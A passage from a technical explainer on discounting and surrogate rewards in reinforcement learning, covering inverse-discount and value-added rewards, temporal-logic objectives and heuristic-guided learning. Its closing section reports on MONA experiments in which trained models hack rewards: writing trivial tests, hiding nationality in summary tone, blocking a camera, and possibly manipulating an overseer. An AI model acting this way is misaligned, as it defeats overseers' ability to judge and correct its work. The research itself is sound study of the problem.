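With the new transitions, both values are a third of the original totals, and the detour correctly has the higher value. With the real transitions, the agent always reaches the room and prefers the direct route. It would make the same mistake with the original rewards at this γ, so rescaling the reward doesn't correct the error.

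The designer could imitate the new transitions by ending some training episodes at random, but only where the transformation lowers a transition's probability. In the 4/5 process at γ = 0.8, the designer would have to keep the process going every time it was about to stop. The designer could instead keep the real transitions and multiply the next state's value by μ(s′)/μ(s), but the agent would then need a different discount for each transition instead of a single γ.

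These obstacles don't matter for planning with a known model, the transformation's usual purpose. In *Computational Complexity Estimates for Policy and Value Iteration Algorithms*, Huang (2015) describes computing μ, building a discounted model and solving it. Finding the exact μ is itself an undiscounted task with a reward of 1 at every step, but a less demanding calculation gives an overestimate that also works.

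Feinberg and Huang show that policy iteration passes through the same sequence of policies in both models, so solving the new model doesn't take fewer rounds. Akian and Gaubert (2013), in *Policy iteration for perfect information stochastic mean payoff games*, had used a similar scaling for two-player games, which also leaves the sequence unchanged. The benefit is theoretical, since limits that others have proved on the number of rounds for discounted tasks now apply to undiscounted ones.

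The guaranteed range of γ wouldn't help a short-sighted agent much either, because it requires an effective horizon of at least K steps. If some policy can keep the Hopper robot going for all 1,000 steps, K is 1,000 and γ must be at least 0.999, which is in the range where training on that robot became unstable.

### When rescaling changes only the rewards

Other weights can allow a lower γ. The new probabilities are valid whenever the expected weight of the next state is at most γ times the current weight. To leave the transitions unchanged, the weights must meet a stricter condition:

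μ(next state) = γμ(current state)

on every possible transition between nonterminal states. Each transition's multiplier is then exactly 1, and the transformation becomes an ordinary surrogate reward. In the two-path task at γ = 0.2, a weight of 5 at the start and 1 after either choice meets the condition. The rewards become 0.1 and 0.5 on the left and 0 and 2 on the right, with discounted sums of 0.2 and 0.4. These are the inverse-discount rewards divided by 5.

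Few tasks satisfy this condition as they stand. If the agent can return to a state after L steps, that state's weight must equal γ^L times itself, which is impossible when the weight is positive and γ is below 1. This excludes every task with a cycle, including the 4/5 process, which returns to its only state after one step. Paths of different lengths between the same two states also break the condition. In the detour task, the direct route requires the room's weight to be γ times the start's weight, but the route through the corridor requires it to be γ² times the start's weight.

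In a task that has one starting state and satisfies the condition, the agent can reach each state after only one number of steps, n. That state's weight is the starting state's weight times γⁿ. Rescaling only the rewards by state therefore always gives the inverse-discount reward, up to a constant factor.

Adding time to the state makes any task satisfy the condition, since the clock moves forward by one on every transition. In the detour task, the room after one step and the room after two steps become separate states. At γ = 2/3, the reward for leaving the first is 2/(2/3) = 3 and the reward for leaving the second is 2/(4/9) = 4.5. The agent values the direct route at 2 and the detour at 2.4, so it takes the detour. Without the clock, no single reward for leaving the room could cancel the discount on both routes, though the value-added surrogate still corrects the agent's choice here.

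## Tasks where no fixed surrogate reward can work

A stationary reward can correct the discounted agent's choice in the detour task, but in the waiting task no stationary reward gives the agent exactly the right set of optimal policies. If the designer must also choose the reward before knowing the transition probabilities, there may not even be a safe one.

### Why the waiting task has no exact surrogate

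Let w be the surrogate reward for waiting and c the one for collecting. Both are constants, because the task has only one state before the end. Waiting forever has a discounted sum of

v = w + γw + γ²w + … = w/(1 − γ).

An agent that collects after t waits receives t waiting rewards and then c, which comes to

w(1 − γ^t)/(1 − γ) + γ^t c = v + γ^t (c − v).

Under the original reward, collecting at any time gives a total of 1, so an exact surrogate would have to make all collection times equally good. Setting the sums for t = 0 and t = 1 equal gives (1 − γ)(c − v) = 0, so c = v. Every collection time is then worth v, but so is never collecting, which has a total of 0 under the original reward.

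A safe surrogate only needs c to be greater than v, which makes collecting at once the agent's sole optimal policy. With γ = 0.9, four of the surrogates discussed so far give:

| Surrogate | Waiting reward w | Waiting forever, v | Collecting reward c | Agent's preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 0 | 0 | 1 | Collect at once |
| Value-added reward | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 | 1 | 1 | None |
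| Advantage reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |
| Penalty of 0.1 for waiting | −0.1 | −1 | 0 | Collect at once |

Both ties hold for every γ below 1. If a value estimate were slightly above 1, the value-added agent would strictly prefer to wait forever.

A safe surrogate can't treat all collection times even nearly alike. Waiting t steps before collecting lowers the agent's discounted return by (1 − γ^t)(c − v), while never collecting lowers it by c − v. At γ = 0.9, a ten-step delay therefore reduces the return by 65% as much as never collecting does, whatever the values of w and c, even though the delay doesn't change the original total.

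This happens because the original total reward jumps when the probability of collecting at each step drops from tiny to zero, while discounted values change continuously. A stationary surrogate that makes all policies with a positive probability of collecting equally good must therefore make never collecting equally good too. The same argument rules out an exact surrogate in any finite task where a sequence of optimal policies approaches one that isn't optimal.

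### Sets and rankings that stationary rewards cannot express

Ties cause a similar problem when someone defines a task by listing acceptable policies instead of by total reward. Abel and colleagues give an example with four policies in which any stationary reward that makes three of them optimal also makes the fourth optimal.

A two-step task shows how this happens. The agent chooses red or blue on each step, its choices don't affect what comes next, and the designer accepts every policy except blue twice. For red-red and red-blue to be equally good, the two colours must earn the same reward on the second step. For red-red and blue-red to be equally good, they must also earn the same reward on the first. Blue-blue then has the same value as the other three.

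The designer can get around this by letting the acceptable policies differ in value, as long as each beats every unacceptable one. With γ = 0.5 and rewards of −1 for blue and 0 for red, the values are 0 for red-red, −0.5 for red-blue, −1 for blue-red and −1.5 for blue-blue. But this doesn't help if the acceptable policies are red-blue and blue-red. Their discounted values always have the same sum as those of red-red and blue-blue, so they can't both exceed the other two.

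Some rankings are also impossible to produce with a fixed reward. Suppose red-red should rank above red-blue, while blue-blue should rank above blue-red. The first comparison requires a higher reward for red than for blue on the second step, and the other requires the reverse. Adding a clock to the state doesn't help, because the two steps already have separate rewards. The designer has to add the first choice to the state, so that the second reward can depend on it.

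Abel and colleagues prove that no suitable reward exists for some sets of acceptable policies, some rankings of policies and some rankings of trajectories. They also give polynomial-time algorithms that determine whether a suitable reward exists for a known environment and return one if it does.

These results matter less for total-reward tasks because these tasks are already defined by rewards. If every episode ends, the value-added reward has exactly the same optimal policies as the total reward.

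### Choosing a surrogate without the transition probabilities

The value-added reward requires V*, which depends on the transition probabilities. If the designer doesn't know these probabilities, there may be no stationary reward that is safe for all their possible values, as a task with two actions shows.

The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal. Action A reaches it with probability p and otherwise fails permanently. Action B reaches it with probability ε and otherwise lets the agent try again from the same state. If ε is above zero, an agent that keeps choosing B is certain to succeed eventually, so B has an expected total reward of 1, compared with p for A. If ε is zero, B never succeeds.

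Suppose the designer has to fix γ and the surrogate rewards before learning ε and p. Let g and f be the rewards when A succeeds and fails, u the reward when B succeeds, and b the reward when B leaves the agent in place. The discounted values are

choosing A: pg + (1 − p)f

repeating B: [εu + (1 − ε)b] / [1 − γ(1 − ε)].

Whenever ε is above 0 and p is below 1, B has the higher total, so a safe surrogate must give B the higher value. As ε falls towards 0 and p rises towards 1, the value of B approaches b/(1 − γ) and the value of A approaches g. Since B's value is higher throughout, b/(1 − γ) must be at least g.

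However, when ε = 0 and p = 1, A has a total of 1 and B has a total of 0. A safe surrogate must then make g greater than b/(1 − γ), which contradicts the previous requirement. No γ below 1 avoids this contradiction.

Knowing which transitions are possible is enough in this example, since a designer who knew that ε was above 0 and p below 1 could penalise A, but it isn't enough in general. Suppose each attempt at B can also fail permanently, with probability q, so that repeating B succeeds with probability ε/(ε + q). When ε and q are both tiny, B's surrogate value is close to b/(1 − γ) whatever their ratio, yet whether B is better than A depends on that ratio. For the surrogate to work, A's surrogate value must therefore equal b/(1 − γ) for every p between 0 and 1, and so can't depend on p. If ε and q are then fixed at the same value, repeating B succeeds half the time, so A is better at p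 = 0.6 and worse at p = 0.4. Neither action's surrogate value changes between these two cases, so the agent chooses wrongly in at least one of them.

Raising γ runs into the same problem. In the task without q, an agent with the original reward prefers B only if

γ > (p − ε) / (p(1 − ε)).

For p = 0.5 and ε = 0.001, the threshold is about 0.999. It approaches 1 as ε falls to 0, so a designer who doesn't know ε can't pick a γ that is certain to be high enough.

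### How time-dependent rewards escape both proofs

The inverse-discount reward makes success worth 1 no matter when it happens, so it reproduces the waiting task's optimal policies exactly. In the two-action task, it makes repeating B worth 1 for every ε above zero and 0 at ε = 0. The value of repeating B no longer approaches the value of being stuck as ε shrinks, so the argument that led to the contradiction fails.

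Surrogate rewards for the waiting task must be able to grow without limit. Suppose every reward lies between −M and M, even if it depends on time. Collecting after t waits and never collecting give the same first t rewards, so their discounted sums differ by at most γ^t (M + M/(1 − γ)). This bound shrinks to zero as t grows, so if all collection times have the same value, never collecting must have that value too.

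Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) proved a general version of this limit for unknown transitions in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*. In their task, one action can reach the goal directly and another leads to a state where the agent may be stuck. If the agent is stuck there, a suitable reward must favour the direct action by some fixed margin. Discounting makes rewards after some number of steps too small to overcome that margin. If the agent does eventually leave for the goal, but usually only after that many steps, the slow action has almost the same discounted value as it would if the agent were stuck. The discounted agent therefore still prefers the direct action, although the slow one is now certain to succeed and may be the better choice. The proof covers any bounded reward, including one that depends on the agent's whole history.

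Unbounded rewards can be hard to learn from. In the two-action task, the average inverse-discount reward on success is infinite when ε ≤ 1 − γ, even though its discounted value is always 1.

With a known deadline, rewards no longer need to be unbounded, but learning is still difficult. Suppose the waiting task lasts at most 100 steps and the state includes the time. At γ = 0.9, the value-added reward for waiting is 0.1 on every step except the last, where it is 0 because nothing remains to collect. Collecting at any time gives a discounted return of 1, and never collecting gives 1 − 0.9⁹⁹. The optimal policies now exactly match those of the undiscounted task, but the agent has to detect a difference of 0.00003 between collecting and never collecting. The inverse-discount reward keeps this difference at 1, but its largest reward is about 34,000.

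### Surrogates for goals stated in temporal logic

Much of the work on these limits concerns goals written in linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "eventually" and "always". The agent tries to maximise the probability that its run satisfies the formula. "Eventually reach the goal" is a total-reward task with a single reward of 1 on arrival, like the two-action task above. Other formulas describe endless behaviour, such as returning to a charger again and again.

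A common approach adds an automaton to the task, a small state machine that tracks progress through the formula and marks some transitions as accepting. With a suitable automaton, the agent's aim is to make infinitely many accepting transitions. A reward of 1 for each accepting transition can fail to achieve this. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018), in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, compare a policy that guarantees an accepting transition every ten steps with one that, with probability 1/2, makes one on every step and otherwise never makes any. Only the first policy always satisfies the goal. But at γ = 0.99 its expected discounted sum is about 10, while the second policy's is 50, and raising γ doesn't reverse the order.

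Their solution adds a target state. Each accepting transition sends the run there with probability 1 − ζ, and the agent maximises its chance of reaching it. A run with infinitely many accepting transitions reaches the target with probability 1, but a run with only n of them still reaches it with probability 1 − ζⁿ, even though it doesn't satisfy the formula. This error shrinks as ζ approaches 1, and Hahn and colleagues prove that every ζ above some threshold gives an optimal policy. A value of ζ is high enough if 1 − ζ times the largest expected number of accepting transitions before a run settles into its long-term behaviour is smaller than the gap between the best and next-best success probabilities.

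*Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives*, by Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2020), turns this into a discounted reward. The agent gets 1 for each accepting transition, and each such reward multiplies the weight of all later rewards by ζ. Steps without a reward aren't discounted. A run with n accepting transitions scores (1 − ζⁿ)/(1 − ζ), which is its chance of reaching the target state, 1 − ζⁿ, divided by 1 − ζ. The guaranteed policy in the example now scores twice as much as the gamble.

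Because this reward doesn't penalize delay alone, actions can again tie as they do in the waiting task. The 2018 paper describes a task with one state and two actions, only one of which makes an accepting transition. Both actions have a value of 1, since the agent can always choose the accepting one later. The paper's software therefore picks at random among tied actions, so the agent is certain to make infinitely many accepting transitions. In the waiting task, the same rule would ensure that an agent with the exact value-added reward eventually collects.

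Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, discount every step with one of two discount factors. An accepting state gives a reward of 1 − γ_B and discounts later rewards by γ_B. Every other state gives no reward and discounts later rewards by γ, which must approach 1 faster than γ_B does. A policy's value then approaches its probability of satisfying the formula, and the optimal policies are correct when γ is above some threshold.

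The experiments used γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999. With these settings, a run that visits an accepting state every 10 steps has a value of about 0.99, but one that does so every 1,000 steps has a value of only about 0.50. Both satisfy the formula with certainty, so the agent could wrongly prefer a quick policy with a 60% chance of success to the slower one. The settings were adequate for a small grid world, where the shortest route to safety had a 0.2 chance of entering a forbidden square. After 100,000 episodes, the agent had learned a longer route that avoided this danger almost surely.

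An agent with a single discount factor can use this scheme too. Alur and colleagues show how to replace the smaller factor with a chance of ending the episode. With the settings above, the designer uses γ = 0.99999 everywhere, ends the episode with a probability of about 0.01 after each accepting state, and raises the reward there by about 1%. This changes the task as well as the reward, but the designer can do it during training without knowing the original transition probabilities.

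The remaining difficulty is choosing the threshold. Alur and colleagues point out that it depends on the transition probabilities in both Hahn's and Bozkurt's constructions, so in practice people choose a high value and hope that it is enough. Even a value that is correct in theory can be too low for a real learner. Hahn and colleagues tested a task in which one path makes accepting transitions for a while and then stops, while the other starts making them only at the end but then continues forever. In theory, the second path, which always succeeds, is better for any ζ between 0 and 1. But with low values of ζ, the learner rated both paths about equally and chose between them at random, so it succeeded half the time.

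### What a learner can guarantee

If an agent tries to learn the transition probabilities first, no fixed amount of experience is always enough. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) show this in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* with a pair of two-action tasks. In each task, one action reaches the goal with probability p per try, the other reaches a trap with the same probability, and otherwise the agent stays put. The tasks differ only in which action can reach the goal. Until the agent has left the starting state, it can only guess which task it is in.

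To choose well with a failure probability of at most δ, the agent needs at least

log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

samples. For δ = 0.1, this is about 1,600 samples at p = 0.001 and 1.6 million at p = 0.000001. The number has no upper limit as p falls, and the agent doesn't know p. Yang and colleagues ran several existing algorithms, including those of Hahn and Bozkurt, and confirmed that they needed more samples at lower values of p.

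The paper's main theorem states that a formula avoids this problem if and only if a fixed number of steps is always enough to tell whether a run satisfies it. "Reach the goal within 100 steps" meets this condition, but "eventually reach the goal" doesn't. For formulas that don't meet it, no learner can guarantee a nearly optimal policy with high probability after a number of samples that doesn't depend on the transition probabilities.

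This limit applies whatever reward the agent uses. The inverse-discount reward would rank all policies correctly in both of Yang's tasks, but the agent would still have to wait until it first left the starting state. Conversely, an agent might learn to maximise a bounded surrogate from a predictable amount of data even if no one knows whether its γ is high enough for the original goal. Yang and colleagues conjecture that the discounted versions of these goals are learnable in this sense at any fixed setting.

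Alur and colleagues found a similar limit when the goal is to stay safe forever. They let the designer change the task as well as the reward, as Hahn does by adding a target state, provided that each step of the new task uses at most one step of the original. Even so, no discounted surrogate built without knowing the transition probabilities can guarantee that a policy nearly optimal for the surrogate is also nearly optimal for safety. A tiny change in a transition probability barely affects discounted values, but it can turn a perfectly safe policy into one that is certain to fail eventually.

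Partial knowledge of the transition probabilities can be enough to choose a surrogate that works. Yang and colleagues cite a 2014 algorithm that provides a guarantee when given the smallest nonzero transition probability. In the two-action task with A and B, suppose the designer knows that this probability is at least 0.01. The hardest case is then ε = 0.01 and p = 0.99, where the threshold for γ is just below 0.9999. The original reward with γ = 0.9999 therefore works for every ε and p that the bound allows.

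### Recent work with average rewards

Another option is to maximise the average reward per step instead of a discounted sum. For the task "eventually reach the goal", Alur and colleagues give the agent a reward of 1 on every step after it reaches the goal. A successful run has an average reward of 1 however long it took to get there, so the expected average equals the probability of success. This method doesn't require knowing the transition probabilities. Alur and colleagues left open whether every temporal logic formula has a suitable average reward.

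*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) shows that stationary rewards can fail even when the designer knows every transition probability. Its example is a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. A car that succeeds eventually repeats the same step forever as a car that never visits, so both have the same average reward. Similarly, all policies in the waiting task tie once all collection times tie.

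Giving the reward a small memory solves the problem. The reward can depend on whether the car has made zero, one, or more than one visit, and equal 1 per step only while the count is one. The paper proves that for every goal in temporal logic, some reward with finite memory works, without knowledge of the transition probabilities. Memory alone wouldn't be enough for a discounted agent, since Alur and colleagues' proof already allows bounded rewards to depend on the whole history.

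The 2024 paper also gives an algorithm that learns optimal policies for these average rewards by approximately solving a sequence of discounted problems. The algorithm doesn't need a single discounted problem fixed in advance, but its guarantee holds only in the limit of unlimited experience, as Yang's theorem requires. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) also uses average rewards for goals of this kind.

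## Surrogates built from approximate values

A designer who can't compute V* may still be able to estimate it. An engineer might know roughly how far each robot position is from the goal, or have records of the rewards that earlier policies earned. Replacing V* with a value estimate h in the value-added reward gives

r̃ = r + (1 − γ)h(s′),

where h is zero after the episode ends. How much an imperfect h costs depends on the size and direction of its errors, and also on whether the episode is certain to end.

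### How far an error can move the agent

Suppose h is within ε of V* in every state. Each surrogate reward is then within (1 − γ)ε of its exact value, and the discounted sum of these errors is at most

(1 − γ)ε × (1 + γ + γ² + …) = ε.

Replacing V* with h changes any policy's surrogate value by at most ε, so the agent's optimal action values also change by at most ε. These values equal Q* under the exact V*, so under h they are within ε of Q*. In the worst case, h lowers the best action's value by ε and raises another's by ε, so the agent still picks the best action if that action's Q* value exceeds every other action's by more than 2ε.

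In the two-path task at γ = 0.2, write h(L) and h(R) for the estimates after going left and right. The discounted sums are

left: 0.5 + 0.8h(L) + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.6 + 0.8h(L)

right: 0 + 0.8h(R) + 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 + 0.8h(R).

The agent goes right whenever h(R) exceeds h(L) by more than 0.25. The true difference is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, so the agent can choose correctly even with poor estimates. With h(L) = 1 and h(R) = 1.3, it still prefers right, by 1.44 to 1.4. Even if the two errors are in opposite directions, it goes right as long as each is below 0.625. The general rule guarantees the correct choice only for errors below 0.5, because it has to hold at every γ, and at γ = 0 the limit in this task is 0.5.

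If the best action leads by less than 2ε, the agent may choose wrongly and lose up to 2ε in total reward. Over T steps, the loss can therefore reach 2εT. At γ = 0 the worst-case loss is almost that large, because errors in h can lead to a wrong choice on every step but the last, when no future value remains to estimate. With ε = 0.1, the agent could lose nearly 200 in total reward over 1,000 steps.

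A higher γ makes the worst case much milder, because the agent takes a smaller share of the next state's value from h and works out the rest from the rewards. To see by how much, let D(s) be V*(s) minus the agent's optimal surrogate value. The total reward that the agent gives up in a step from s to s′ is, on average,

D(s) − γD(s′) + (1 − γ)[h(s′) − V*(s′)].

In the sum over an episode, each state after the start contributes 1 − γ times two errors, D and h − V*, neither of which exceeds ε. The starting state contributes at most ε, so the whole loss is at most

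ε + 2(1 − γ)ε(T − 1).

For an error of 0.1 over 1,000 steps, this is about 2.1 at γ = 0.99.

### Heuristic-guided reinforcement learning

Cheng and colleagues built a training method around this reward, which they call heuristic-guided reinforcement learning. Their original task has its own discount factor, which they write as γ and take to be below 1. A mixing coefficient λ between 0 and 1 then sets how much of the future the agent works out for itself. The agent receives the reward

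r + (1 − λ)γh(s′)

and trains with the lower discount factor λγ. For a total-reward task, the original γ is 1 and λ becomes the agent's discount factor. At λ = 0 the agent relies on h for everything beyond the next reward, and at λ = 1 it doesn't use h at all.

The agent acts in the original task, and the program changes the recorded rewards before learning from them. The designer can raise λ towards 1 during training, so a poor estimate eventually stops mattering.

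Cheng and colleagues prove that the agent's loss on the original task is the sum of two terms, regret and bias. Regret measures how badly the agent solves the surrogate problem. It adds up how far each action falls short of the best surrogate action, over the states that the agent really visits. Bias comes from the surrogate problem being the wrong one. With Ṽ for the best achievable surrogate value, it is

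V*(start) − Ṽ(start) + (1 − λ) × expected sum of γ^t [h(s_t) − Ṽ(s_t)] over the steps t = 1, 2, …

The split into regret and bias still works at γ = 1 if episodes end. In the two-path task with λ = 0.2 and an estimate of 1 for both later states, left has a surrogate value of 1.4 and right has 1.2, so a perfectly trained agent goes left and loses 1. Its regret is zero, and its bias is (2 − 1.4) + 0.8 × (1 − 0.5) = 1, which accounts for the whole loss. A badly trained agent that went right would have a regret of 0.2 and a bias of −0.2, and would lose nothing.

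A small λ shortens the agent's horizon, which usually makes the regret easier to reduce with limited data, but it leaves more of the decision to h. To bound the resulting bias, Cheng and colleagues suppose that h is within ε of V* everywhere, possibly after adding the same constant to every state's estimate. Then

bias ≤ ε(1 − λγ)² / (1 − γ)².

For γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.9, this bound is (0.109/0.01)² × ε, or about 119ε. It is loose, because at λ = 1 it still allows a bias of ε even though h has no effect there. An intermediate line of the proof simplifies to a tighter bound, 2(1 − λ)γε/(1 − γ), which is about 20ε for the same settings.

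| Original γ, with λ = 0.9 | Published bound | Bound from the intermediate line |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 119ε | 20ε |
| 0.999 | about 10,200ε | 200ε |
| 0.9999 | about 1,000,000ε | 2,000ε |

Both bounds grow without limit as γ approaches 1, so neither gives any guarantee for a total-reward task. The earlier bound of ε + 2(1 − γ)ε(T − 1), where γ is the agent's own discount factor, still applies if the episode has at most T steps.

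### A tiny overestimate in the waiting task

The growth of these bounds reflects a real failure. Suppose the original task is undiscounted, the agent's discount factor is 0.9, and the designer estimates the value of the waiting state at 1.001 instead of 1. Each wait then earns 0.1 × 1.001 = 0.1001, so waiting forever has a discounted value of 1.001, while collecting at once is worth 1. Because of an error of 0.001, the agent strictly prefers to wait forever and loses the whole total of 1.

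Any overestimate, however small, has this effect. But with an estimate of 0.999, waiting forever is worth 0.999, so the agent collects at once. An estimate of zero also works.

The agent's action values have changed by only 0.001, which is within the general bound. But waiting and collecting have the same Q*, so an error of any size can do harm, and there is no limit on the number of steps. A deadline would prevent the loss if the agent could see the time left. The agent would wait until the last step, where h has no effect, and then collect.

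If the original task has a discount of its own, the agent tolerates some overestimation. In Cheng and colleagues' notation, it prefers to wait forever only if h exceeds

1 + (1 − γ) / ((1 − λ)γ).

With λ = 0.9, the designer can overestimate by about 10% at γ = 0.99, about 1% at γ = 0.999, and not at all at γ = 1.

The waiting task also shows that the 20ε bound can't be improved. At γ = 0.99, an overestimate just above 0.101 reduces the agent's total reward by 1. Subtracting half of that overestimate from every estimate leaves an error of about 0.0505 in both the waiting state and the end state, so the loss is about 19.8 times the error.

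That calculation treats the end of the task as a state with its own estimate, where the agent stays forever. If training episodes stop there instead, adding the same small amount to every other estimate can keep the agent from finishing, much as a constant bonus on every step can.

### Estimates that err on the low side

Low estimates are safer in the waiting task, but they can also lead the agent to make the wrong choice. In the two-path task at a discount factor of 0.2, suppose the designer correctly sets h(L) to 0.5 but sets h(R) to 0.7 instead of 2. Neither estimate is too high, yet the agent goes left because h(R) exceeds h(L) by only 0.2, less than the 0.25 needed to make it go right.

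Cheng and colleagues identify a condition under which the harm from low estimates stays small. They call h improvable if every state has at least one action for which

r + γ × expected value of h(s′) ≥ h(s).

The value function of any actual policy meets this condition. So does h = 0 when no reward is negative. If h is improvable and the original γ is below 1, the agent's best surrogate value is at least h in every state, so the sum in the bias formula can't be positive. The remaining bias is at most

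(1 − λ)γ × expected sum of (λγ)^(t−1) [V*(s_t) − h(s_t)] over the steps t = 1, 2, …

along the path of an optimal policy. Low estimates elsewhere no longer enter the bound. If h is at most ε too low along that path, the bias for γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.9 is at most 0.91ε, compared with 20ε for errors in either direction.

For total reward, where γ is 1, the argument still works if every episode is certain to end. The bound is then at most ε, however long the episode lasts. In the two-path task, the bound is 0.8 × (2 − h(R)). Going left loses 1 unit of total reward compared with going right, so the agent must go right if the bound is below 1. This happens when h(R) is above 0.75, the same threshold found earlier when h(L) is correct.

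The condition is too weak at γ = 1 when an episode might never end. In the waiting task, waiting gives no reward and leads back to the same state, so an estimate of 1.001 satisfies the inequality even though it is too high. The condition excludes this estimate when γ is below 1.

A designer can build improvable estimates from logged data with pessimistic methods, which lower the estimated value of actions that the data cover poorly. Cheng and colleagues prove that h is improvable if it comes from action values that never exceed the reward plus γ times the next state's estimate. The data still need to cover the states that an optimal policy visits, or h will be far too low there. Search algorithms such as A* normally require the opposite, estimates that never underrate a state, because they might never explore an underrated route.

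A poor policy can still provide a good estimate. In a chain of ten states, Cheng and colleagues compared the values of a random policy with those of a short-sighted policy. The random policy earned less from the starting state, but its values rose and fell along the chain much as V* did. At λ = 0.5, the agent found the optimal policy when h was set to the random policy's values, but not when it was set to the short-sighted policy's values.

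### Tests on simulated robots

Cheng and colleagues tested the method on five simulated robots, using soft actor-critic, an algorithm that learns a policy and its action values with neural networks. In one task, a robot arm received −1 on every step until it reached a target. The value estimate was the current reward minus 100 times the distance to the target. The original discount factor was 0.9 and λ was 0.5, so the agent's effective horizon fell from 10 steps to about 1.8.

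For the other four robots (Hopper, HalfCheetah, Swimmer and Humanoid), they first trained soft actor-critic for 200 iterations, saving 50 policies of varying quality. These policies produced about 500,000 recorded steps for each robot. They then trained a neural network to predict the return from each state and used its predictions as h. On Hopper, the original discount factor was 0.999 and λ stayed near 0.95, which cut the effective horizon from 1,000 steps to about 20.

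The comparisons included soft actor-critic trained on the original reward, with and without an initial policy that imitated the recorded data. They also included imitation alone, potential-based shaping with the same h, and a reduced discount with h = 0. Cheng and colleagues ran 30 random seeds and scored the policies on undiscounted reward.

On the arm task, heuristic-guided learning reached the best performance much sooner, while soft actor-critic struggled to learn with either the original or the shaped reward. Learning was also faster with the heuristic on the other four robots, although the gain on HalfCheetah was small and the Swimmer agent may have settled on a worse policy. Lowering the discount with h = 0 gave no improvement over the original reward with the same initial policy, so the faster learning depended on the value estimate.

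Potential-based shaping did worse than the original reward. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the change in the scale of the values and to the long horizon, which shaping leaves in place. Their results on Hopper provide some evidence that the horizon matters. Performance fell at constant values of λ above 0.98, even though a higher λ means less bias.

These comparisons also favored the method in some ways. Cheng and colleagues tuned λ separately for each robot, on top of settings already tuned for soft actor-critic. The estimates for four of the robots came from policies that soft actor-critic had trained on the same tasks, so the measured speedup leaves out the experience needed to produce h. The method saves experience overall only when such data already exist.

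Cheng and colleagues also tried a more pessimistic estimate, which gave unfamiliar states the lowest return seen in the data. It helped slightly on HalfCheetah and did worse than the ordinary estimate on Humanoid and Swimmer, though it still beat plain soft actor-critic. This estimate didn't satisfy the conditions of their theorem, so the result doesn't directly test the theory.

They then used PPO on 16 video games, with the same settings for every game and 20 runs each. Heuristic-guided learning did better on half of the games and about as well on most of the others. The value estimate for each game came from policies saved during an earlier run of eight million steps, the same length as the runs in the comparison.

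### When an overseer supplies the future value

So far, any departure from the original optimum has counted as an error. Sometimes the designer wants one. An agent may earn a high reward in a way the designer never intended, which is known as reward hacking, and maximising the total more accurately would only make this worse. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose training with a horizon of one step and letting an overseer judge how useful each action will be later. MONA stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. The agent maximises

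immediate reward + overseer's approval.

This is the value-added reward with a discount factor of 0 and the overseer's judgement as h. Farquhar and colleagues call Cheng's method formally similar, but they aim to stop the agent from learning plans whose value the overseer can't see.

Suppose the reward of 2 in the two-path task comes from tampering with a sensor. An overseer who sees no good reason to go right might value the state on the right at 0.3 and the state on the left, correctly, at 0.5. With discount factor γ, the agent values going left at 1 and going right at 0.3 + 1.7γ. It goes left at γ = 0, as the designer wants, but goes right and tampers once γ exceeds about 0.41. A higher γ makes the agent rely less on h, which reduces both its vulnerability to mistakes in h and the overseer's influence.

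If approval equals the optimal future value, the surrogate is the exact value-added reward, and the one-step agent is optimal for the original reward except when there are ties, as in the waiting task. Farquhar and colleagues also prove that if approval equals the future value under an expert's policy, the agent does at least as well as the expert on the original reward.

In Farquhar and colleagues' first experiment, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model rated the tests for validity and correctness but was not told to check how much they covered. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the first model learned to write trivial tests. For one sorting problem, it repeated a single test with an already sorted list, then wrote code that returned its input unchanged. The one-step version scored lower on the training reward but higher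 on separate, reliable tests. The experiment used ten seeds for each version.

Filan (2025) interviewed David Lindner, a co-author of the paper, in *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, and pointed out that correct but trivial tests should earn full reward in one-step training too. Lindner replied that the rating model probably also favoured more thorough tests, and that this was probably the main reason the one-step agent didn't write trivial ones. The team hadn't run a version that rewarded correctness alone. The experiment therefore shows that a short horizon removes an incentive to cheat, but the good behaviour also depended on the overseer's slight preference for better tests.

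The second experiment used invented loan applications. A model summarised each application without mentioning nationality, then decided whether to lend using only its summary. In the training data, nationality predicted the rewarded decision perfectly, while income minus expenses predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. When Farquhar and colleagues changed only the applicant's nationality, the model's score fell sharply. The one-step model scored about as well as a model can without using nationality, and the same change had little effect on it.

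The cheating returned when approval was based on real outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of the model make the loan decision from each summary and used the resulting reward as approval. The one-step agent again learned to convey nationality in its summaries. This approval was better informed about the future, by the standard of the original reward, than an overseer's judgement, which was a disadvantage here.

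The third experiment used a small grid world in which the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects this, but an agent that blocks the camera can push in a second box and get more reward. Farquhar and colleagues derived the approval from the values of a policy that behaved as intended. The one-step agent learned the intended behaviour, while agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera. When noise was added to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task reliably. Even with a lot of noise, agents with some horizons performed well without blocking the camera.

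Farquhar and colleagues expect an agent trained this way to earn less of the original reward, since it won't learn good plans that the overseer fails to appreciate. Their example is a 2016 move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. In 2025 they advised against using the method on the systems of the time, whose reward hacking people could still mostly detect and correct.

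One-step training also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming task, a model could write code that recognised each test input and returned the expected answer. Filan also raised an objection Richard Ngo had made in 2020, that the agent can exploit errors in the overseer's forecast. An overseer might approve the opening of a book because they expect it to sell well, without realising that the finished book would be propaganda. Farquhar and colleagues accept that the agent still has an incentive to manipulate the overseer at each step, and they recommend steps short enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately.

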